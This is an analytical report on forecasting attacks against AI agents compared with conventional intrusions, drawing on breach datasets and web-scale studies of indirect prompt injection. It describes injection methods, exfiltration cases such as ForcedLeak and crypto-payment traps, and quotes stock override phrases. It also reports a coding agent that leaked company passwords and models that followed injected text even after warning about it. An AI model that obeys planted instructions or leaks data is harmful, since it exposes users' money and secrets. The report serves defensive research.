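# Forecasting attacks on AI agents compared with conventional cyberattacks

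## What is being compared: conventional intrusions and attacks on AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by reading email, browsing the web, running code or making payments. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, offers a similar working one. Attackers can target such an agent, but they can also use conventional attacks, which are intrusions or frauds by methods that predate agents, such as phishing emails, stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software. These methods work whether or not the victim uses AI.

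Defenders have expected attackers to shift toward AI systems for some time. In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested that prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into text that a language model processes, might become the "SQL injection of the future", as Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) recalled. But Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) acknowledges that criminals had turned to AI systems less than many security leaders anticipated. This carries some weight because Proofpoint sells email security and gains from alarm about new threats. The company speculates that attackers have too little reason to change while targeting people still works. Google, after scanning public web pages for planted instructions, also suggested that attackers had little incentive, because such attacks used to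 be difficult and the AI systems they reached often could not carry out the malicious action reliably. Phishing and flaws in public-facing applications were together the entry points for 47% of the intrusions that Microsoft's responders investigated in the year to June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026).

A defender with a fixed budget has to judge how long this will last. Money spent on restricting agents cannot be spent on stronger logins, and buying protection two years too early or too late has a cost.

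### A conventional intrusion, step by step

An attacker may begin with a phishing email that leads an employee to a fake login page. The attacker needs working addresses and a pretext that fits the company. The mail filter may catch the message, or the employee may ignore or report it. Instead of a fake page, some attackers use ClickFix, a technique in which a bogus prompt persuades the user to run a malicious command. According to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*, ClickFix was the starting point in 12 of the 27 cases of password-stealing malware that the security company Elastic confirmed between April and September 2026.

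The attacker then has to log in, which requires knowing which service the password is for and getting past any second login factor. A phishing-resistant factor can stop the attack at this step. In Elastic's cases, the login came an average of eight minutes after the infection, which leaves little time to change a password.

Once inside, attackers look for something worth stealing. The first account is often not enough, and Microsoft found that attackers harvested more credentials in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with valid accounts. Attackers also have to find the valuable files, learn who can open them, and copy them out without setting off an alarm. Tight access rights slow this down, and monitoring may expose it.

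Extortion is the last step. The attacker needs a rough idea of what the data is worth to the victim and a way to collect payment, and the victim may refuse to pay. IT-Online's *Security threats to look out for in 2027* (2026) reported that TrendAI, another security vendor, expects ransomware operators to combine ransom demands with data resale and fraud from the same breach.

Conventional intrusions are not easy, but the attacker can see the results of each action. A failed login returns an error and a shared drive displays its folder names, so an intruder usually knows when they are blocked and can try another approach.

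### An indirect prompt injection, step by step

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and enters the manipulative text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from November 2024 in which social engineering, such as posing as an administrator, extracted $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent called Freysa. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, email or file, without using the agent directly. The user is the victim.

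Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), when most researchers still assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the assistant read the page. They also argued that the attack takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, which could give criminals an economic motive. In practice that motive has been weaker than the argument suggests, partly because of the steps an attack involves.

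In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an attacker emails instructions to a user whose agent manages their inbox. The attacker must know or guess that the recipient runs an agent and that the agent reads mail from strangers. For other agents, Greshake and colleagues list channels such as web pages that a search will retrieve, code in public repositories, and text that users copy and paste themselves. Proofpoint found criminals advertising a tool that generates calendar invitations containing injected text. An invitation can enter the victim's calendar before anyone accepts it, and a mail agent may summarise it without any action by the user. The attack fails if no agent reads the text or if a filter removes it. The sellers seem unsure of their product, and Proofpoint thought it debatable whether an agent would process text from the part of a PDF where one tool had hidden it.

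The agent then reads the email, and the text enters the model's context window, the text the model works from. Brodt and colleagues note that getting the instructions into the context window may be enough if they ask for something the agent does every day, such as forwarding a message. If the instructions ask for something the model has been trained to refuse, the attacker also needs a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safety training. The same text can work on one run and fail on the next because a language model's output varies.

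If the model follows the instructions in the text, the agent uses its own permissions to search the inbox and collect the sensitive messages, so the attacker needs no password. The attacker does need to know which tools the agent has, or to write instructions general enough for the model to find out. The attack fails at this step if the agent lacks the necessary tool, or if a person must approve the action and reviews it carefully.

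Finally, the attacker has to get the data out by email or web request, or the money out by a payment. A list of approved destinations can block this, but such lists go out of date. Brodt and colleagues describe ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agent platform that used an expired web domain, bought for $5, which was still on the approved list.

An attacker who plants text for an AI agent to read does not need a stolen login or a patient search, and a single poisoned page can reach every user whose agent retrieves it. But the attacker sees less of what happens. The planted text usually has to contain the whole plan, and if nothing comes back, the attacker may not learn whether the model refused, the tool was missing or nobody opened the email.

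Brodt and colleagues treat the whole sequence as a form of malware, which they call promptware, with seven stages: initial access (the injection), privilege escalation (the jailbreak), reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and action on the objective. Reconnaissance comes after entry, whereas a conventional intruder usually scouts first. In the persistence stage, the instructions survive in the agent's memory or in a document it keeps retrieving. In the command and control stage, the agent keeps fetching new instructions, which would give the attacker back some of the lost control. Attackers can skip or merge stages.

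They applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report in the abstract that at least 21 of these reached four or more stages, but the counts in their table by period add up to 22. No attack from 2023 got that far, while 15 of the 21 attacks from 2025 and January 2026 did. None went beyond five stages, and only two of the 36 set up command and control through prompts alone. Most of the entries are researchers' demonstrations, so the trend shows what skilled people can do to these products and is weak evidence about what criminals are doing.

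### Why the model confuses instructions with data, and why permissions decide the damage

SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, worked because carelessly written code mixed commands with data. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the user's input to the database in a form that the database engine never executes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains why language models have no equivalent fix. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nothing in that process separates instructions the model must follow from text it should treat only as data. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and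 a candidate hides a line in a CV that the system treats as an instruction.

Developers can mark the untrusted text, or train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither creates a boundary between instructions and data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a formal measure of this separation and a dataset to estimate it. Every model tested, all of them now old, fell short of high separation, and the usual remedies either helped little or made the model less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model's architecture by rotating the numerical representation of data tokens, so that the model can tell them apart from instructions starting at its first layer. Models with this change separated the two better, even without special safety training. Some attacks still work against models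 with better scores, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have the complete fix that SQL injection got.

He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can cause it to misuse. On that view, the designer should assume that injections will sometimes succeed and judge the potential damage by the worst that someone with direct access to the agent's tools could do. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that an injection that does little in a sandboxed agent with few tools could lead to data theft in an agent with stored credentials and broad file access.

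The researcher Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", described in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, allows an agent any two of these without human approval, but the inbox agent has all three.

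Many real agents probably have more access than they need, too. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents inside customer databases and project trackers often run on an employee's own credentials. In a survey of 501 US IT and security professionals at organisations with 1,000 to 10,000 employees, commissioned by the email security vendor IRONSCALES, 49% said that agents could reach email or messaging, and 30% said that they could reach finance, billing or payment systems. Manky (2026), writing on behalf of the security company Fortinet in *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders*, points out that an attacker who hijacks such an agent needs no flaw in its software. Excess access is an old problem, however. Microsoft said that most of what its own red teams (staff who attack the company's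 systems to test them) exploit "has nothing to do with AI", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*. Cutting standing access therefore protects against both kinds of attack, which matters to anyone dividing a budget between them.

### Four classes of attack

Published predictions often blur the comparison. Kaspersky's forecast for 2027, as Gibson (2026), in *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027*, summarised it, is that attacks "involving" AI agents will become increasingly common. That could come true with agents as the victims or as the weapons. Four classes keep the cases apart:

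- Conventional method on a conventional target. The phishing intrusion above is one.
- Conventional method on an agent or its infrastructure. In March 2026 an attacker used a stolen publishing token to release backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. No model had to misread anything.
- AI-specific method on an agent, meaning an attack that works only because a language model interprets the attacker's text. In GeminiJack, a demonstration from December 2025, sharing a document or calendar invitation was enough to make Google's Gemini Enterprise leak company data.
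- AI used as the attacker's tool. Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first data breach by an AI agent in September 2026, according to Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*.

Some cases fit two classes. An autonomous bot carried out the LiteLLM backdoor attack, for example, which targeted agent infrastructure and also used AI as a tool. It helps to classify each case by its target first. An attack on an agent or its infrastructure then belongs to one of the two agent classes, whatever tools the attacker used, and the fourth class holds only attacks on conventional targets. An AI-written phishing email therefore counts as a conventional attack in the comparison with attacks on agents.

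An add-on for an agent, such as a skill or a tool server, can contain both conventional and AI-specific attacks. A skill is a package of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions to call, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to data and software. Malicious code in either is a conventional method, while malicious text written for the model to follow is an AI-specific one.

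Other cases are harder to classify. The s1ngularity malware of August 2025 arrived in tampered software packages, then ran the coding agents it found on victims' machines to search for secrets. Because the target was the secrets rather than the agents, the fourth class fits best, though this is debatable. Elastic also saw attackers run commands through victims' Claude Code and ChatGPT applications. Nobody can classify those cases without knowing how the attackers gained that control.

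An agent that causes harm with no outside attacker belongs in none of the four. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that sent a file of company passwords to an external AI service in ten sessions over three weeks while doing routine work. Surveys can count such accidents along with attacks. IRONSCALES reports that 77% of organisations had an agent or tool act on content that proved "malicious, misleading, or unauthorized", and 57% reported a confirmed case. That wording can include incidents with no attacker.

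### What a forecast can be about

A forecast for any of these classes can be about attempts, successes, losses or the share of all incidents. Successes equal attempts multiplied by the success rate, and losses equal successes multiplied by the average loss per success. The share is the number of successful attacks on agents divided by the number of all successful attacks, so it also depends on the number of successful conventional attacks.

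These quantities can part company, as a pair of invented years shows.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on agents | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Success rate | 4% | 1% |
| Successful attacks on agents | 40 | 30 |
| Average loss | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Total loss | $2 million | $3 million |
| Successful conventional attacks | 960 | 1,470 |
| Agents' share of all incidents | 4% | 2% |

In a hypothetical two-year comparison, attempted attacks on AI agents triple in the second year, while successful ones fall by a quarter. Losses rise by half because the remaining victims had given their agents more authority. Attacks on agents halve as a share of all attacks because conventional attacks grew faster. Four forecasters, each using a different one of these measures, could all describe the second year correctly and appear to contradict one another.

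The IRONSCALES survey shows something similar in real data. In 2026, 84% of organisations still reported deepfake incidents, but the average loss among those that lost money had fallen from roughly $280,000 to $225,000 in a year. Attempts on agents are also difficult to count, because thousands of agents may read a planted web page, or none may. A forecast of attempts therefore has to specify whether it counts pages or the agents that read them, since the totals would be very different. Losses matter most for the defender's budget, but a scan of the public web can count only what attackers have planted.

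## Measuring how attackers get in today

To calculate what share of break-ins involve AI agents, a forecaster needs a count of all the other break-ins, and nobody has a complete one. Forecasters usually rely instead on yearly reports from companies that investigate breaches or collect data on them. These reports are good for ranking conventional methods but much worse for finding out whether anyone has been attacking agents.

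### Who is in the samples

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. More than 22,000 of them were confirmed breaches, in which an unauthorised party obtained data. The cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers. Verizon adds its own investigations and publicly disclosed incidents, and converts every case into VERIS, a shared vocabulary for recording who did what, to which asset, and with what effect.

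Verizon includes an incident in its dataset only if at least one category of action, such as hacking or malware, is known, so it excludes breaches that nobody could explain. It also excludes incidents that harmed only individuals. If an attacker hijacks the shopping agent on someone's home computer, Verizon leaves the case out even if the victim documents it thoroughly.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on a narrower set of cases. Its figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, carried out in 2025. The cases come from organisations that brought in outside investigators, which probably tilts the sample toward serious intrusions. High-tech companies were the largest group at 17%, followed by financial firms at 14.6%. Verizon and Google both sell security services, so they have a reason to stress danger in general, but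 less reason to favour one entry method over another.

### How an investigator assigns a cause

Investigators usually work backwards through whatever logs survive. Verizon's entry figures record the "first initial action we can determine", which may not be the first thing the attacker did. Mandiant's "stolen credentials" category typically covers cases where the earliest sign of trouble is an attacker logging on with a valid account. This is often just the earliest step investigators could trace, and the password may have come from malware, an old leak or a phishing email deleted months ago.

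Mandiant calculates its entry percentages only from investigations in which it identified the entry method. Verizon also excludes unknowns, which it treats as unmeasured, but it keeps "other", which means the analyst knew the value but VERIS had no label for it. Excluding unknowns can make a method's share much larger. If investigators failed to find the entry method in 30 of every 100 cases (an invented figure), a method used in 32% of the remaining cases would be confirmed in only about 22% of all cases.

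Verizon's chart of action categories covers 22,624 breaches, but its chart of specific asset types, such as web servers or mail servers, covers only 9,723. For more than half of the breaches, then, the records apparently did not show what kind of asset the attacker had reached, a detail that would be needed to count attacks on agents.

### The leading methods

| Entry method | Verizon, year to October 2025 | Mandiant, 2025 |
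|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software vulnerability | 31%, up from 20% | 32%, first for the sixth year running |
| Stolen credentials | 13%, down from 22% | 9%, down from 16% |
| Phishing by email | 16%, unchanged (includes text messages) | 6%, down from 14% |
| Live deception, mostly by phone | 6%, about the same | 11%, up |

Mandiant's next largest category is prior compromise, at 10%, up from 8%. In these cases one criminal group breaks in and hands the access to another. Compromised or malicious websites account for 8%, insiders for 6% and break-ins that came through another organisation for 5%. The remaining 13% is "other", which includes tampered software packages, password guessing and ClickFix.

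Both companies rank software exploits as the most common way in, and Verizon's patching data fit that result. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to finish a fix rose from 32 days to 43.

The year-on-year changes deserve more caution than the ranking. This year Verizon added pretexting, in which the attacker deceives the victim with an invented scenario, to its list of tracked entry methods. Some cases that would have counted as credential abuse now count as pretexting. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been 16% instead of 13%, so a third of its apparent fall comes from relabelling.

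The pool of cases also changed. The previous edition had 12,195 confirmed breaches, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), so the sample nearly doubled. Verizon says it recruited more contributors and collected more cases in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. In such a campaign, attackers can use one flaw in a widely used product against hundreds of victims, which could raise the share of breaches attributed to exploits even if most attackers haven't changed their methods. Verizon's stated margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points, covers only random sampling error.

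Verizon's report finds that people contributed unintentionally, at some stage, to 62% of breaches. This is up from 60% the year before, an increase Verizon considers too small to analyse. Security vendors often repeat the 62% figure, but it doesn't measure an entry method, so a forecast should not use it as the share for phishing. Attacks that deceive people appear in 21% of the breaches. The share for stolen credentials also depends on whether one counts only their use to gain entry (13% of breaches) or their use at any stage (39%).

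### Why the datasets disagree

Ransomware appears in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data and 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Verizon gathers data in bulk on ransomware groups' activity and acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented because samples are so easy to find. Mandiant investigates the cases its clients bring, which include long espionage operations and North Korean IT workers hired under false identities.

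The gap is even wider for third parties. Verizon finds them involved in 48% of breaches, while Mandiant gives them as the entry route in 5%. Differing definitions explain most of this gap. Verizon counts a breach if a vendor contributed to it in any of several ways, including through a vulnerability in a product the victim bought. Mandiant counts only cases in which the attacker used a foothold in one organisation to reach another.

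A third disagreement is over phishing. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) ranked it first, at over a third of the cases in which responders could determine how the attacker got in. The report covers a later period than Mandiant's, and a few cases can change the ranking in a single quarter. Phishing had not led Talos's list since the second quarter of 2025. The mix of victims also differs from Mandiant's, with public administration and health care each supplying 24% of Talos's cases in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft's figure of 47% for phishing and public-facing applications together comes from another group of clients.

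Figures for cloud systems may be a better basis for comparing attacks on agents with conventional attacks than overall figures. Company agents mostly work on cloud mailboxes, documents and customer records, so an attacker who might target an agent is probably choosing among the methods used against cloud systems, not those used against an unpatched firewall. In Mandiant's cloud investigations, voice phishing was the most common method at 23%, followed by third-party compromise at 17%, stolen credentials at 16% and email phishing at 15%. Exploits, the most common method across all its investigations, accounted for 6%.

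### Losses, complaints and claims

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from victims, who usually estimate their own losses. Many complaints concern frauds in which nobody broke into a computer, such as a fake investment or a forged invoice. IC3's totals are therefore a better measure of money taken by deception than of how intruders enter company networks, and adding them to a count of breaches would mislead a forecaster. Someone whose AI payment agent followed an instruction planted by an attacker would most likely report an unauthorised payment, because that is what appears on the bank statement.

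IC3 is also one of Verizon's sources on ransoms, along with firms that negotiate and trace payments. In that data, the median ransom paid in 2025 was $139,875, down from $150,000 the year before, and 69% of victims did not pay. These figures measure what attackers collect, which is often far less than victims lose. Verizon's review of the year estimates that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped production for five weeks, caused £1.9 billion in damage.

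Insurers see only cases where the victim had a policy, the policy covered the event and the loss was large enough to claim. Claims data can give better loss figures than complaints because someone has checked the amount, but an agent that leaked documents without interrupting business might never lead to a claim.

### No box for an attack on an agent

VERIS sorts actions into seven broad categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. None of these is specific to language models, and neither are the entry methods that Mandiant defines. VERIS also has finer labels within each category, and analysts can describe a case in free text. But people who forecast from the published charts can't see a type of attack that the charts don't count separately.

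The hijacked inbox agent described earlier is hard to classify in VERIS. The social category is reserved for attacks that exploit people, and Verizon's light-hearted definition of a person as an asset includes the words "No AI chatbots allowed". Hacking means getting around a logical security mechanism, but the agent had permission to do everything it did. Misuse, the use of entrusted privileges for an unintended purpose, is a closer fit. An analyst who thinks the agent made a mistake could also choose error.

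The category assigned to a prompt injection matters because Verizon's entry chart, the one most readers quote, excludes breaches it classifies as misuse or error. A prompt injection filed under either would be missing from the chart, even if the investigator fully understood what happened.

Under Mandiant's definitions, the same case could be classified in several ways. It would count as an exploit only if the flaw had a CVE identifier, the catalogue number given to publicly known vulnerabilities. It might count as email phishing if the investigator found the message and assumed the employee had fallen for it. If the agent runs on an employee's credentials, the logs may show only that employee's account reading and sending mail, which looks like a stolen password or a dishonest employee. If the logs have expired, the case is not included in the percentages.

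Some attacks already happen in which the attacker uses AI tools after getting in, which a chart of entry methods cannot show. Mandiant investigated a tampered software package that installed QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer that then used the victim's own AI tools to search for files, much as the s1ngularity malware did. The attack belongs in Mandiant's "other" group because it began with a software supply-chain compromise.

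The same problem arose on a larger scale in 2025, when attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift and used them to take data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Drift is a chatbot for sales websites, so the theft arguably counts as a conventional attack on the access that an agent held. Verizon discusses it under third-party involvement and accurately describes it as a compromise of one vendor followed by theft from a second vendor's platform, but does not record whether the first vendor's product was an AI system. Verizon does advise special attention to service and machine accounts because attackers will probably use them in a "potential agentic AI future".

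Verizon's reviewers assume that an odd finding is more likely to be a data collection problem than a discovery. This is sensible for a dataset of 22,000 breaches, but it may make it harder for the first few real cases of a new cause of breaches to pass review.

If a publisher adds a category for attacks on agents, the figure will rise from zero in its first year. That rise could be misleading, because a change in coding can raise a figure even if attacks haven't changed. Verizon's 2025 edition put network devices at 0.3% of breaches, but the figure for the same year became 1.5% after Verizon changed how it codes remote access. Forecasters who rely on such a category should state whether past cases will be recoded.

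### What a count of zero is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 of every 1,000 breaches begin with a prompt injection, and that investigators recognise one in four of them. In a dataset of 1,000 breaches, the expected number of recognised cases is 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.5. For rare and independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing none as e<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is the expected number. With λ = 0.5, that is about 61%. Finding no cases would therefore be the most likely result, even if about two of the breaches had begun with a prompt injection.

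The answer depends heavily on the recognition rate, as the same invented attack rate shows in a small and a large dataset.

| Share of cases recognised | Expected count in 1,000 breaches | Chance of a zero | Expected count in 20,000 breaches | Chance of a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 14% | 40 | practically none |
| One in four | 0.5 | 61% | 10 | 0.005% |
| One in ten | 0.2 | 82% | 4 | 2% |
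| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Finding no such cases among 20,000 breaches, in a dataset as large as Verizon's, would be very strong evidence that they are rare if investigators caught even one in four. But if the coding scheme has no place to record them, the last row applies and more data does not help. Rounding can also hide them, because a chart in whole percentages would show 40 breaches in 20,000 (0.2%) as 0% or fold them into "other".

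The Poisson formula assumes that cases are independent, which they may not be. A single poisoned document could hit dozens of companies in one week. Investigators trained on the same checklist would tend to recognise all of those cases or none, which makes a count of zero more likely than the table shows.

The calculation can also start from a count of zero and give the highest attack rate that remains plausible. If investigators recognise every case, finding none in 1,000 breaches rules out rates above about 3 per 1,000 at the 95% confidence level. If they recognise only one case in four, the limit rises to about 12 per 1,000. In that second situation, a forecaster who began with even odds between a rate of 2 per 1,000 and a rate of practically zero should move to about 38% for the first and 62% for the second.

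## Measuring attacks on AI agents outside the laboratory

Breach reports have no category for hijacked agents, so researchers search web pages and the registries from which people install agent skills for malicious instructions planted to hijack agents. They can find an attempt long before any victim reports one. However, they usually can't tell whether an agent ever read the instructions, and a web crawl doesn't reach those planted in private inboxes or shared company documents.

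### Searching the public web

Google published its scan in April 2026. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a monthly snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages, most of them static. The archive includes blogs, forums and comments but skips sites that require a login or block crawlers. That leaves out most social media, where Google says people have also seen prompt injections.

The scan had three stages. A pattern search picked out pages with phrases such as "if you are an AI". Gemini, Google's language model, then assessed the intent of each passage and whether it belonged in the surrounding document, and people reviewed the results. The later stages were necessary because most of the pattern matches came from articles explaining prompt injection. The scan would miss an attack that avoided the familiar phrases, because the later stages only covered pages that the pattern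 search had picked out.

Most of the remaining cases were pranks, notes meant to improve AI summaries, attempts to promote sites in search, or attempts to keep AI readers away. One site lured AI readers to a page that streams endless text. Google found a few injections aimed at stealing data, but the example it showed was a website author's experiment. Other pages told the assistant to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw little sign that attackers were using the data-theft prompts security researchers published in 2025.

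Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If cases are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between two counts is about the square root of their sum, which is 7.6 for 25 and 33. A rise of 8 could therefore easily be chance, but a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 could not. Snapshots also differ in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. At the same rate per page, a crawl of 3 billion pages would contain about 50% more malicious cases than a crawl of 2 billion.

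Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered some 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Two reviewers checked the 27,860 matches in the crawl, labelling near-identical ones in groups, and confirmed 12,075 as prompt injections. Counting phrase matches alone would have given more than twice the confirmed number.

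The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. The study's headline total, 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages, is higher because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Censys alone accounts for 1,700 of the 2,042 hosts. The researchers obtained the Censys and Shodan results by searching for the same kinds of phrases, so there is no corresponding count of pages without an injection. Only the crawl figures can therefore be used to calculate a rate.

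The number of instances is also a poor guide to the number of people planting them. The researchers grouped similar wordings into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of instances. One template, an instruction to the model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, while another appeared 1,463 times on two hosts. Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections on their own sites, and comments and other input from visitors accounted for only 1.4%.

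Few of the injections were attempts at theft.

| Purpose of the injected text | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because one instance can have several purposes. Nine of the 13 data-theft attempts targeted only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, and four targeted secrets. Another 157 instances contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database, which the table includes under disruption. Theft and destructive commands together make up about 1% of the total. A forecast of "prompt injections on the web" would mostly predict how often website owners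 use them against crawlers.

Many of these injections were old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. This doesn't show how fast the total is growing, because the researchers looked back only at pages that had an injection in October 2025, which leaves out pages whose owners had removed one before then. Measuring growth would take repeated crawls, like Google's, that report absolute counts, as Khodayari and colleagues did.

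### What security companies caught

Security companies also find planted instructions through data that their products and threat hunters collect. This can reveal pages that a crawl misses, but the companies seldom report how many pages they checked.

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, lists 22 techniques for building and hiding injected text and describes 12 cases. The most elaborate attack it reports targeted an AI system that reviews advertisements. In December 2025 the researchers reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 injection attempts telling the AI system to approve the advertisement. The page's creator had made text invisible, encoded it, repeated it in several languages and labelled the layers.

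Attackers could plausibly make money by tricking an AI ad reviewer, because they need only its approval, and the approved advertisement then earns money from human buyers. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an ad reviewer in use.

Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker intended, since defenders can rarely tell which injections succeed. A hidden comment telling an AI system to delete its database is therefore rated critical even if no system with a database ever reads the page. Of the cases, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of cases, so 14.2% could mean about 3 in 21 or about 3,000 in 21,000.

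How a company collects its cases also affects what they look like. Visible plain text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, while Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of their instances as invisible to human visitors. About half of their instances were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten web pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". One gives an AI agent step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Another directs the agent to a donation link, and a third contains a command to delete files. Sewani did not test whether any of these attacks worked.

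Several of the ten look like jokes. One page contains an instruction to write a poem about corn, another contains an instruction to insert the word "cows" into summaries, and a third labels its injection "AI funnies". The page with a request for a secret API key also has an instruction not to reveal "the flag", so it looks like a hacking puzzle in which players hunt for a hidden string. The exact sum and detailed steps in the PayPal text would suit a prank as well as a real attack, though Sewani takes them as evidence of a weapon ready for use. Sewani reports no payment.

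Sewani also argues that wording shared across sites suggests organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found heavy reuse of templates, which is consistent with that, but people also copy phrases they have seen online. A shared payment account or server would be better evidence. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

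One case with that kind of link had appeared by mid-2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site posing as documentation for a Python package. The page contained hidden instructions for any agent trying to fix a coding error to buy a $3 developer licence by card, as well as code to send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account whose ten repositories linked to similar traps. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the company suspects the small sums, of $1 to $5, are meant to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

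The page asked human visitors for the same payment, so it was also an ordinary online scam. The wallet had received only payments larger than the amount requested, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used it in earlier attacks. The absence of payments for the requested amount is evidence against agents having paid in cryptocurrency. The wallet's records can't show whether any agents paid by card, because card payments don't appear on a public blockchain.

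A second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden text with instructions for AI systems to rank it first for searches such as "DeBank Login". This attack would mainly use the agent to reach a person, who would then have to trust the recommendation.

Adding the three companies' lists together would count some sites twice. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the PayPal page, and a site selling running shoes appears in both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's. All three companies sell products that block such pages, so they have a reason to publish alarming examples and to describe an attempt as an attack.

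### Whether models obey text found in the wild

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different injections at random from the text they had collected and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked every run by hand. The models followed the injected text in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

| Format given to the model | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
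|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Stripping a page to plain text removes the clues in the markup that a passage was hidden, so the model is more likely to treat the passage as ordinary content. A company that does this to save money may therefore make its agent easier to hijack.

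The researchers warn against reading the low rates for HTML and raw responses as resistance, because many of those pages were too long for the model to process. Excluding the runs that failed for this reason closes only part of the gap, raising the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. This correction would be too small if attacks in the excluded runs would have succeeded more often than those in the other runs.

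Small open models were the most vulnerable, following the injection in 8% of plain-text runs (about 24 of 300). The closed-source models followed it in 5 of 800 runs across all formats and pointed it out in about a quarter of their runs, but the study included only two such models. In six cases across the study, a model warned about the instruction and still followed it.

These figures are poor estimates of the risk of theft. The task was to summarise pages, and an injection counted as successful even if it only made the model switch to German. Most of the sampled instructions were probably equally harmless, since attempts at theft were rare in the collection.

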